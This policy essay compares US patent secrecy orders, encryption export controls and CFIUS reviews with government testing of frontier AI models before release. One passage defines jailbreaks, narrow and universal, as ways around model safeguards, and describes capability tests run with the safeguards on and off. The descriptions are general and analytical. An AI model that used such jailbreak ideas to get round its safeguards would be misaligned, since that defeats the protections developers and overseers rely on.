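# Compelled Security Review of Private Technology: Patent Secrecy, Encryption Export Controls, CFIUS Agreements and Frontier AI Testing

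## What compelled security review is

Compelled security review is an examination of privately owned technology, by or for a security agency, that the owner cannot refuse without losing a legal right or breaking the law. The United States has practised it for more than seventy years. Inventors have faced it when applying for patents, software companies when seeking to sell abroad, and firms with foreign buyers before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs. In these cases the government gained a say over who could see, buy or own the technology, even though it had often been developed without public money.

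Federal testing of AI models is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release and disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic an export order that led the company to take two models offline for all customers.

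### Where the definition stops

A government that buys software can demand to inspect it first as part of procurement. A supplier who refuses loses that customer but may go on selling to everyone else. Losing the government's business can still hurt. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026, and the company was still fighting the decision in court in June (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

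A company may also submit a product for review voluntarily. Before launching Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, Anthropic had the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute test the model's safeguards for weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A developer can decline such testing or stop it partway through without losing any rights. The safety accord that President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), is voluntary in the same way. Six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but the deadline does not make their commitment enforceable.

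Ordinary product safety approval is harder to distinguish from compelled security review because it is also compulsory. A drug maker cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. But the FDA considers whether a medicine will help or harm the patient who takes it, using criteria that the applicant can read beforehand and evidence that the applicant mostly supplied. A security agency considers what a hostile state or a criminal could do with the technology or learn from it, and the evidence may be secret even from the owner. Anthropic complained that the letter it received gave no specific details of the government's concern.

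### The three regimes

An inventor who receives a patent publishes how the invention works and in return can stop others from using it for a term of years. Publication can be a problem when the invention has military uses, so the U.S. Congress passed the *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, which became law on 1 February 1952. Filing a patent application triggers the review. The Patent Office shows applications that might be sensitive to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order, which forbids disclosure of the invention and withholds the patent. An order can apply even to an invention that a private person developed and funded alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, covering both government-funded and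 private inventions.

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the President draw up a Munitions List of military items that need a licence for export. Until 1996 the list included most encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department decided on licences with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, whose Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover products with both civilian and military uses. Under both departments, the controls applied only to exports, which could include disclosing the software to a foreign person. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* found no statutory restriction on using encryption inside the United States.

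The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American businesses, which may give the buyer access to a company's technology. The committee dates from 1975 and at first rested on executive orders. In 1988, amid worry over Japanese purchases of American defence suppliers, Congress wrote the review process into section 721 of the Defense Production Act, and it expanded the law in 2018 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The committee can review an investment that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business, or a smaller stake with certain privileges in a business that handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Its members, drawn from nine departments and White House offices, can clear a deal outright or on the basis of a mitigation agreement, a binding contract in which the companies accept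 security conditions. Only the President can prohibit a deal. Mitigation figured in 12 per cent of the notices filed in 2025, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026).

### Six questions for every regime

These regimes grew up separately and use different vocabularies. Six questions make them comparable.

1. What triggers the review? An owner who can see the trigger coming can decide whether to go ahead, change the plan or stay away.
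2. Who reviews? The office that signs a decision may have little part in making it. The Commissioner of Patents signs secrecy orders, but has no discretion to refuse once a defence agency has reached its conclusion.
3. By what standard? Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, it is enough that publication "would be detrimental to the national security" in the opinion of the agency head. The section does not define detriment.
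4. What can the reviewer order? The possibilities run from silence about an invention to changes in a product's design, limits on who may work with it, and the forced sale of a business.
5. How long may it take? CFIUS has 45 days for a review and normally up to 45 more for an investigation, after which the President has 15 days to decide. A secrecy order lasts a year, but the agency behind it can have it renewed year after year.
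6. What recourse and compensation does the owner have? An applicant under a secrecy order can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim money for the damage. An exporter whose product stood on the Munitions List could not ask a court to review the listing.

The answers have to be read together, because a strict standard does little to help an owner whose case can go undecided for years. A loose standard does less harm where a deadline forces an early decision and an outside body can overturn it.

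### Compulsion and leverage

Suppose an engineer in Ohio designs a new encryption chip. She can build, use and sell it within the United States without going through any of these reviews. If she applies for a patent, the defence agencies may read her application. If she ships the chip to a customer in Germany, she has to follow the export rules. If she sells a controlling stake in her company to a foreign investor, CFIUS may want to know what the investor will have access to. She could avoid any of these reviews by giving up the patent, the foreign market or the deal.

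Leverage leaves the owner legally free to refuse a review but attaches a loss to refusing. Under legal compulsion, the owner must comply or break the law. Most of the precedents start with leverage and add compulsion later. Once a patent secrecy order is in force, an engineer who wilfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. In its annual report for 2024, CFIUS counted 116 short-form declarations, 36 of them mandatory. But the committee can also open a review without a filing, and the President can order a buyer to give up a company it has already bought.

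How free owners are to refuse review depends on what they would lose by refusing. An inventor can sometimes keep an invention as a trade secret and still do well. Software companies in the 1990s had less choice. The Congressional Research Service reports that they argued it was impracticable to develop separate products for the domestic and foreign markets. If they were right, export rules also helped determine what Americans could buy at home.

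For the same reason, the word "voluntary" in an AI programme is weak evidence that companies are free to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), read the June executive order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models at the end of that month, after the company had agreed to steps against misuse of Fable 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Such an agreement is hard to call voluntary when the product is off the market until the parties reach it.

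### Models, weights, jailbreaks and tests

The AI models discussed here consist mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts while processing enormous amounts of text and other data. When a user types a request, the computer uses the weights to calculate a reply. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, which makes the weights a target for theft. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the category changes as new models arrive. The executive order uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for models whose ability in cyber operations passes a certain threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models meet it, using a classified testing process.

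Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and give customers access to the model through a website or an API, which lets other companies' software use it. The developer can then log and filter requests and switch the model off, as Anthropic did within hours of receiving its letter. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall them after that, and a user with some skill can train the safeguards away, so a review must come before publication to make any difference.

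Export law also applies differently to the two ways of releasing a model. Sending a file of weights abroad looks much like any other export of technology. But after the June order, an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad sends its model a question and gets an answer.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, such as disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one. Anthropic distinguishes between narrow jailbreaks, which draw out some information in particular circumstances, and universal ones, which open up a wide range of forbidden capabilities. In a statement defending its own product, it wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that it suspected no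 provider could currently make a model fully resistant. If that is correct, a reviewer who required perfect resistance would never clear a model, so a workable standard has to specify how serious a jailbreak must be to block approval.

A pre-release capability test is an attempt to find out what a model can do before the public can use it. The testers get access to the model and give it tasks from the field that worries them, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it. They score the results, often against those of earlier models or human experts. They may run the tasks with the safeguards off, to learn what the model is capable of, and again with the safeguards on, to learn how hard it would be for an ordinary user to use that capability.

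A specialist can read a patent application and see what the invention is for, but nobody can yet examine a model's weights and tell with any confidence what it can do. The reviewer has to run the model, which takes computing power, expertise and time. Under the executive order, reviewers could have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. Completing an attack in the test shows that the model has the ability, but failing may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt.

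## How a patent application is placed under a secrecy order

Patent secrecy began in the United States as a wartime measure. A 1917 statute let the Commissioner of Patents keep an invention secret until the end of the First World War if publishing it might help the enemy or endanger public safety. Congress revived the power in July 1940, before the country entered the Second World War. Congress intended the new orders to last two years, but they stayed in force until the war ended. The Commissioner then lifted more than 6,500 of them. By 1951 nearly 2,400 orders were in force, and that year the Invention Secrecy Act made the power permanent.

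During a declared national emergency, a secrecy order lasts until six months after the emergency ends, instead of the usual limit of one year. The emergency that President Truman declared in 1950, during the Korean War, remained in effect for almost three decades, so agencies did not have to start renewing their orders every year until 1979.

### From filing to order

Suppose the Ohio engineer applies to patent her encryption chip. *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* (2022), a chapter of the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) examiners' manual, sets out how the office handles her application. Staff must keep it confidential at first, but the office normally publishes it 18 months after filing, even if it has not yet decided whether to grant the patent. Anyone abroad can then read how the chip works, so a security review has to happen before publication.

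The USPTO's Licensing and Review unit screens every application, including provisional ones, according to a copy of the office's guidance on USPTO.report. The fullest public account of the screening, the USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office*, dates from 1991. At the time, screeners worked mainly from the Patent Security Category Review List, in which the defence agencies describe the kinds of technical data whose publication might do harm, and also consulted the export control lists.

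Two editions of the category list are public, one from 1971 and a redacted one from 2009. Both have 22 headings, with almost identical wording, including computers, propulsion systems, navigation equipment and "miscellaneous". An engineer could guess from these that an encryption chip would attract attention, but could not check because the government has not released its current criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in its report on the 2018 figures. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy to inventions that matter to the nation's economic security, but the statutory test is still national security.

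If the Commissioner thinks publication "might" be detrimental to national security, he must let the defence agencies inspect the application. At the Pentagon, the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) circulates it to the armed services through a web-based system and returns the Defense Department's collective recommendation, as DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews* describes. The Department of Energy also reviews applications, as can any other body the President has designated as a defence agency, including Homeland Security, which has had that status since 2003. Everyone who reads the application must sign a dated acknowledgement for the file, which gives the engineer a record of who saw her design.

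To obtain an order, an agency must conclude that publication "would" be detrimental, which is a stricter test than the screeners apply. When an agency asks for an order, the Commissioner issues it and notifies the applicant. In the 1990s, roughly 3 per cent of applications fell into the listed categories, and 5 to 10 per cent of those that the military reviewed were placed under an order.

The process is shorter when the government has a property interest in the invention, for instance because a contractor developed it with defence money. The interested agency then need only believe that publication "might" be detrimental, the lower of the two tests in the U.S. Code. That agency, not the Patent Office, screens the application's technical content. A private inventor formally has more protection, because the Patent Office must first find that publication "might" be detrimental and a reviewing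 agency must then conclude that it "would" be. But the Patent Office can help the inventor only by not referring the application for that review.

The statute sets no deadline for the agencies. Under the rules in USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), the office will not publish an application under review until at least six months after filing or three months after referral, whichever is later. An agency that wants to keep an invention secret has good reason to act within the first six months, because after that the owner may generally file for patents abroad.

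### What an order forbids

A secrecy order covers the invention itself as well as the application. It also covers any other application that contains a significant part of the same material. The engineer may not describe the chip in a journal article or a sales brochure. Unless the order permits it, she may not disclose the invention to anyone who did not already know about it, including her own employees.

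If she told American citizens in the United States about the invention before the order, she must also inform them of the order and the penalties. If she told a foreign national, she must not mention the order to him, and she must report to Licensing and Review his name, what he learned and when he learned it.

How tightly the order binds her depends on its type. The Patent Office issues three:

| Type | When the office uses it | What the owner may do |
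|---|---|---|
| I | Unclassified technology with military or space uses that is subject to export controls | Disclose it for legitimate business purposes within the export rules |
| II | Classified or classifiable material whose owner has a security agreement with the Pentagon | Share it as the rules for classified information allow |
| III | Cases that fit neither of the other types | Disclose it only with the Commissioner's written consent or under a permit |

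Type I orders are the lightest and most common, accounting for 355 of the 674 new orders in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. In the Patent Office's 1991 account, the Pentagon's reviewer checked whether the technology appeared in the Militarily Critical Technologies List, a classified guide with cross-references to the Commerce Department's export list and the rules for the State Department's Munitions List. The order cited the relevant entry to define its scope. The owner could still make and sell the product in the United States, and could sell it abroad with any export licence required, provided that everyone involved knew about the order. The Patent Office wrote that compliance "essentially reduces to" compliance with the export rules. But the owner could not publish the invention or get the patent.

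This borrowing stretched a 1983 law that allowed the Pentagon to withhold unclassified technical data with military or space uses if it possessed or controlled the data. The Patent Office acknowledged in 1991 that the Pentagon was applying the same procedures to all patent applications, including those it neither possessed nor controlled. The practice has a logic, since a published patent would give foreign readers information that the owner could not lawfully send them. But it also means that an agency can treat an entry on an export list as the finding of harm that the Act requires.

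The restrictions under the other two types can differ greatly for the same invention, depending on who owns it. A defence contractor with a Type II order can discuss the work with colleagues who have the right clearance. A private inventor without a security agreement gets a Type III order. According to the 1991 account, such an inventor did not have to store the papers as classified documents, because the government could not classify an invention in which it had no interest, but could not discuss them with anyone new unless the Patent Office agreed. The office now often attaches a permit that relaxes this restriction.

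Reviewers sometimes chose a Type II order because the patent attorney had a security clearance, even though the inventor had none. The order also gave a classification level without marking which passages were sensitive, so the holder had to treat the whole application as classified.

### Renewal, petition and appeal

Patent examiners normally keep examining an application under a secrecy order. If they find the invention patentable, the office notifies the owner and the agency and suspends the case. If they reject it, the owner must appeal to keep the application alive, but the office will not normally schedule a hearing until the order ends. An agency can have the application sealed if it shows that even examination might jeopardise the national interest.

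To renew an order, the agency must tell the Commissioner each year that it has made "an affirmative determination" that the national interest still requires secrecy. The Commissioner must then renew it. The Patent Office rescinded 40 orders in fiscal 2024, out of 6,155 in force when the year began, and none in fiscal 2021. So few orders end that the one-year limit gives an owner little reason to expect release, though some of these inventions may well remain sensitive for decades.

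An owner can petition the Commissioner to lift the order, and must state whether the invention arose from a government contract. If she argues that the order is futile because the material is already public, she must give the details of the earlier publication. She can also ask the agency informally which passages are sensitive and offer to remove them. This works only if the remaining text still explains how to make and use the invention, as patent law requires.

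The Patent Office forwards the petition to the defence agency whose opinion led to the order, and that agency decides it, according to USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026). If the agency denies the petition, the owner has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the Patent Office. The rules provide for a hearing and require that both the owner and the agency be notified of it.

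Few owners file a petition. More than 6,000 orders are in force, but the Patent Office expects only about five petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 to change one or permit a disclosure. Many owners are defence contractors, who may have little reason to object to secrecy. Others may consider petitioning the same agency a waste of time. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

### Foreign filing and penalties

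The Act also requires inventors to get a licence before filing abroad for any invention made in the United States, whatever their nationality. Otherwise, they could avoid the review by patenting first in another country. No licence is needed once a US application has been on file for six months without a secrecy order.

Most applicants hardly notice the requirement because the Patent Office treats every US application as a request for a foreign filing licence and reports the result on the filing receipt, according to USPTO's *Foreign Filing Licenses* (2022). An inventor who wants to file abroad before filing at home must petition the office and include a copy of the material. The office expects 6,948 such petitions a year, far more than the number of secrecy orders. The licence also covers the export of technical data needed for the foreign application, so the applicant doesn't need separate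 clearance from the State, Commerce or Energy departments.

Anyone who files abroad without a required licence loses the right to a US patent on the invention, and any US patent already granted on it is invalid. The patent office can grant a licence retroactively if the filing was an honest error and the application disclosed nothing covered by the secrecy provisions. It expects 144 petitions a year for these licences. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

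The same criminal penalties apply to a person who knows about a secrecy order and wilfully discloses the invention. The owner can also lose property rights in the invention, because the Commissioner may hold it abandoned from the date of the violation. The owner then forfeits every claim against the United States based on the invention, including any claim to compensation.

An applicant under a secrecy order can still ask to file in the 18 countries that have reciprocal security agreements with the United States, most of them NATO members. Under the NATO agreement, a country that receives such an application automatically imposes its own secrecy. The United States does the same for its allies, and nine of the new US orders in fiscal 2024 were of foreign origin. The applicant must file separately in each country because the European Patent Office has no such agreement. An international application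 still under an order when the treaty deadline passes counts as withdrawn.

### How many inventions are affected

The Patent Office had 4,942 secrecy orders in force when fiscal 2006 ended on 30 September (Aftergood, 2006, *Patent Office Reports on Invention Secrecy*). The total has risen by about a third since then. A "John Doe" order covers a private invention in which the government has no property interest.

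| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,445 | 139 | 21 | 21 |
| 2015 | 5,579 | 95 | 36 | 15 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

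The figures up to 2024 are the Patent Office's own, as published in notices by the Federation of American Scientists (2013, 2015), its later reports on fiscal 2017 and 2018, and its table for 2020 to 2024. The 2025 figures are less certain because the Federation's table of official figures stops at 2024. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web essay that must have been updated after its stated date, gives the 2025 total and the numbers of new and rescinded orders. *Your patent sucks*, a video, gives the same total and the 18 John Doe orders. The total is consistent with the earlier figures, since 6,471 plus 102 new orders minus 30 rescinded ones is 6,543.

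The number of new orders almost tripled in fiscal 2024, to 356. The Navy and the Air Force asked for 281 of them. The NSA sponsored two, its first in the five years the table covers. The reason for the increase is not clear from the published counts.

It is also strange that there were no John Doe orders that year, because the Pentagon sponsored 102 Type III orders, the type it uses for owners without a security agreement. Both figures can be correct, since an owner without such an agreement can still have taken government money. But the number of John Doe orders went from 29 to 1, up to 25 and then to zero, which may reflect changes in how officials classify applicants as much as changes in whom they restrict. In 1991, by comparison, private inventors received 506 of 774 new orders. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that most orders cover inventions developed with government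 backing.

Very few patent applications lead to secrecy orders. The Patent Office's director, Squires (2026), told Congress in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that there were about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, up 2 per cent on the year before. Based on the unofficial count of 102 new orders, about one application in 4,700, or 0.02 per cent, led to an order. For John Doe orders the figure is about one in 26,000. In fiscal 2024 the share was higher, at about one in 1,300. These figures are approximate because an order may concern an application from an earlier year.

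### What the screening misses

Only a patent application starts the review, so the defence agencies will not see a design that the Ohio engineer keeps as a trade secret, even if it would be useful to a foreign army. She could also publish the design before filing, because the Act punishes disclosure only once an order is in force. Export controls might still apply, however, and she would lose patent rights in many countries. Inventions made abroad also go unreviewed, because the Patent Office does not send American patent applications for them to the defence agencies.

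The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy to report it to the government within 180 days, unless a patent application already describes it. The Invention Secrecy Act imposes no similar duty for other dangerous technologies.

The reviewers also judge the invention from a document. They are not required to build the device or see it work, and the Patent Office cautions that an order does not indicate an invention's value. A document is often enough for their purpose, because an applicant must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so the reviewers can see roughly what a foreign engineer would learn. They are more likely to make mistakes when the description is wrong or incomplete. They may suppress a device that would never have worked, or let one through because its inventor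 did not recognise or mention its military use.

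## What secrecy orders cost, and how inventors fought them

A secrecy order can ruin a deal even if it lasts only a year. In 1955 David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, had the United Mine Workers interested in financing production of a rubber-based explosive. His patent application was under a secrecy order from March 1956 to April 1957. Moore told Congress in 1980, when he was about 102, that the union lost interest. The Navy had earlier accepted a free 20-pound sample for testing. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the test report went to 43 government laboratories and contractors but not to Moore, who learned only 19 years later that the test had gone well.

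### Claiming compensation

Under section 183 of the Invention Secrecy Act (*Right to compensation* in the U.S. Code), an owner can claim compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order, the government's use of the invention, or both. Earlier laws allowed compensation only for government use, and only if the inventor had offered the invention to the government. Congress dropped both conditions in 1951, which the House committee saw as an exchange for continuing secrecy in peacetime.

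Before the Ohio engineer can claim compensation, she must take her application through examination, at her own expense, until the Patent Office tells her that it would grant the patent if not for the order. She then applies to the agency that asked for secrecy, which can settle with her. If they cannot agree, the agency may award her up to 75 per cent of what it considers just compensation, and she can sue for the rest.

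She can also skip the agency, wait until the order ends and the patent issues, and then sue in the Court of Federal Claims (Maune 2012, *Patent Secrecy Orders*). The two routes are open to different people, and in 1980 Judge Davis called the text that sets them out "somewhat baffling". Thirty years later, a federal appeals court held that section 183 gives no claim for government use after the patent issues, according to the law firm Finnegan (2010).

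The agency has no deadline for answering a claim. Farrand Optical, which had developed a bombsight during the Second World War, negotiated for five years and turned down an offer of $30,000. When it sued, the government argued that the company had not exhausted its remedies with the agency. The court let the case proceed because otherwise an agency could keep an owner out of court by never making an award. Another court thought nine months was too short a wait. Maune proposed a two-year limit.

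Long secrecy orders also shorten the time a patent is in force. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and its owner can recover at most five of the years lost to secrecy.

### What counts as damage

Courts award no compensation for a secrecy order itself. The owner has to prove that the order caused her to lose money. Section 183 mentions only "damage", but judges have interpreted it in light of the 1951 hearings, where participants expected claimants to bring "real concrete evidence".

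James Constant, who had designed a system for identifying vehicles automatically, was under a secrecy order for 15 months from May 1970. He argued that the order had made him fall behind competitors at a critical time. The court rejected his claim in 1982. No American market for such systems had ever developed, and Constant had neither built nor tested his own before the order ended. The court also refused to reimburse what he had spent on getting the order lifted.

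James Linick had a better commercial record. In 1995 he had sold patents on munitions that correct their course in flight to the Swedish arms maker Bofors for $2 million. The Patent Office put a secrecy order on his application for an improved version in 2002, at the Army's recommendation, and on two related applications in 2008. Linick asked the Army for compensation in March 2008. He waited almost three years for a substantive answer and sued for $2.5 million while he waited. He testified that he had approached officials from several Asian countries but could show them very little, and that he had only a business card at a meeting in Japan.

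Judge Wheeler ruled for the government in *Linick v. USA* (2012). Linick had been free to market his technology from 1997 until August 2002 and had found no buyer. None of the foreign officials had cited the secrecy order as a reason for declining, and he had never asked for permission to tell them more. Wheeler wrote that Linick "cannot have it both ways" in response to his argument that he could not ask for permission without a serious business contact and could not win one while he had to keep quiet.

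The Indiana Lawyer's *Congratulations, your genius patent is now a military secret*, a reprint of a 2016 Bloomberg story, calls this an "ironclad Catch-22". Linick's case is not the best example, since an inventor who found no buyer in five years of being free to sell might well have found none afterwards. The rule is harsher on someone whose idea is new when the order arrives, because she has no sales to point to and the order prevents her from making any.

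Maune argues that the government should not be able to call an invention worthless after insisting on its secrecy. But an invention can be dangerous in the wrong hands without being worth much to a buyer. The Army's patent lawyer testified that the Army wanted Linick's inventions kept secret even though it had no interest in developing them. Maune's proposal for a compensation board is more persuasive. The board would set a royalty based on an invention's usefulness, novelty and development costs, so the owner would not have to prove lost sales.

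Few owners have sought compensation for secrecy orders. The House Committee on Government Operations heard that the Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, while the military had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders since 1940. The department had settled eight claims, five of them only after the owner sued, and had denied ten. Congress had paid one more inventor through a private bill. The other ten were still pending, five of them in court.

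Two of the largest settlements went to big companies. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961, plus a licence agreement, and General Electric received $400,000 in 1977, plus $875,000 for a licence. In both cases the government had used a radar invention for years after the wartime secrecy order ended, so the sums are weak evidence of the harm done by secrecy alone. Defence agencies held that an order did no damage if the government was the only intended customer and did not use the invention. The committee concluded that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

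### Damnjanovic v. U.S. Air Force

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who worked as engineers for Detroit's water department, thought an aircraft could confuse heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid behind it. They applied for a patent on 28 July 2007. The Patent Office issued a secrecy order on 22 January 2009, at the Air Force's request, and in November 2011 told them the claims were otherwise allowable. They applied to the Air Force for compensation the following summer. At some point FBI agents visited their house to make sure they understood how serious the matter was.

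A second secrecy order followed on 21 November 2013, and on 20 March 2014 the government rejected their claim in full. The couple sued on 14 May. Their *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2014) sought compensation for lost sales and foreign patent rights, although the six-month rule had left them free to file abroad for about a year before the first order. It also asked the court to make the agencies write rules for handling such claims. If those requests failed, the couple wanted the court to strike down the Act for violating their rights to free speech and just compensation. They argued that the Act required them to prove a loss while forbidding the marketing that could have proved it.

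The government then lifted the secrecy and asked the court to dismiss the case. It said the invention posed no threat because the spraying technique would suit only a few aircraft and needed cumbersome equipment. The Indiana Lawyer points out that this had probably been true for years. The complaint came less than six months after the second order, which supports Beydoun's suspicion that the lawsuit had changed the Air Force's mind.

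In September 2015, the court in *Damnjanovic v. U.S. Dept. of Air Force* (2015) granted the government's motion in part. It dismissed the constitutional challenge because the secrecy orders were no longer in effect and any harm was in the past, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The claim for money remained, and the government settled it in December for $63,000.

The couple did better than Constant or Linick, but their settlement set no precedent for later inventors. An agency that fears losing a constitutional case can lift the order and pay a modest sum. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks the government does this deliberately because its legal basis for keeping private information secret is "very vulnerable".

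### Two ciphers and the press

Publicity had worked much faster in 1978. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device during research partly funded by the National Science Foundation. The university's affiliated foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida, one of his graduate students and the foundation received a secrecy order. The order, which the NSA had requested, gave no reason and did not explain how to appeal.

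Davida first heard about the order in a telephone call. The order required him to report the names of everyone who had a copy of his technical report, which he could hardly do, because his department's secretary might have sent it to anyone who had asked. The university's chancellor wrote to the National Science Foundation for help. Before its director could answer, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* broke the story and *The New York Times* picked it up. On 15 June, eight weeks after the order, Davida received a one-paragraph document cancelling it.

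Carl Nicolai and his partners waited longer than Davida for their secrecy order to be lifted. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, they had designed the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio that was also adaptable for telephones. They applied for a patent on 20 October 1977 and received the order at about the same time as Davida received his. Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978 and granted the patent in February 1980.

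The NSA's own staff had disagreed about the scrambler. A declassified history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) records that the research and communications security directorates did not want to classify it. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, noted that many unclassified systems already used spread spectrum, the scrambler's basic technique, and that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate wanted secrecy, and Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, sided with it.

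Press coverage clearly mattered in Davida's case. Inman said it had brought the order to his attention, and that a committee of senior staff then found it unwarranted because the material was already in the open literature. The coverage's effect on Nicolai's order is harder to judge, because two of the three directorates had opposed secrecy from the start. Inman's chronology is also hard to reconcile with the NSA's history. He said he created the senior committee after the Davida story broke and that it had reviewed Nicolai's application, but the history dates that review to April 1978, the month both orders went out.

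### Inman's case for control

In October 1978 Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director. The agency feared that civilian cryptographers would publish methods similar to those protecting US government messages, which could help foreign codebreakers read those messages. Inman said he had personally authorised the Nicolai order, because where experts were uncertain "we should err on the side of national security".

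Inman had less sympathy for Davida's complaint about academic freedom. He argued that people who apply for a patent intend to profit from their work, and that if Davida had published in a journal "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". Davida answered that most of the profits would go to his university, which could spend them on research. Inman's argument raises a problem for the NSA's position, since a foreign codebreaker could learn as much from a journal article as from a patent.

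Outside patents and exports, the government had no general power to stop private cryptographers from publishing. Inman indicated that he would like authority like that in the Atomic Energy Act, which lets officials treat nuclear information as secret even if a private researcher produced it.

A House subcommittee held hearings on these questions in February, March and August 1980. Inman testified that the two 1978 cases came from "inadequate Government attention" to the law rather than from a fault in it. A board of the NSA's most senior staff now had to approve any request for an order. The agency had seven orders left in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

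The House Committee on Government Operations praised the reduction but didn't accept that better management was enough. No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Since 1958 only three appeals had reached the Commerce Department, and in each case the order ended before the Secretary decided. The committee had asked for someone from the office of the Secretary of Defense to lead the Pentagon's witnesses, but the office sent no one, which the committee took as a sign that nobody there knew enough about the law to discuss it. Among other reforms, the committee recommended a full annual report to Congress on the secrecy system.

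### Voluntary review of academic papers

Inman had meanwhile been seeking an agreement with academics. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. The agency hoped the group would recommend legal restraints on research and publication, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000). The group instead proposed a two-year experiment in which authors could send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The NSA would give its opinion on the risks to national security and could ask for changes, but authors could refuse them or choose not to submit papers at all.

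The House committee worried about how the group was reaching its conclusions. The group's public members had accepted "on faith" that civilian cryptography posed threats that the NSA could not name. In September 1980 they still had not received a 1978 Justice Department opinion on whether the government could constitutionally restrict cryptographic research under the export rules.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) dates the start of the review to 1980, which seems slightly early because the group was still deliberating that autumn. The procedure began as a two-year trial but was still running in 1996. By then the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and the council saw no lasting harm to academic research. This is encouraging, but researchers with the most sensitive results may have been the least likely to submit them.

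Researchers who could ignore the review still needed grants. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, that it would not pay for parts of a project because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman did not want the NSA's money, and he asked what would happen if the agency decided to classify his work and he refused. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would go on funding cryptography.

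### Few orders, hidden criteria

The best defence of patent secrecy is that it restricts few people who have not already agreed to keep secrets. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. All but 43 of those orders covered applications that arrived with classification markings. Contractors may welcome an order if it keeps rivals from learning about their inventions.

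Steven Aftergood, who tracked the programme for the Federation of American Scientists, describes most inventions that emerge from secrecy as "fairly mundane". In 2016 the Patent Office granted a munitions patent that two British inventors had applied for in 1990. The federation's *Patents Granted to Two Formerly Secret Inventions* found "no obvious adverse impacts" from withholding that patent and one other.

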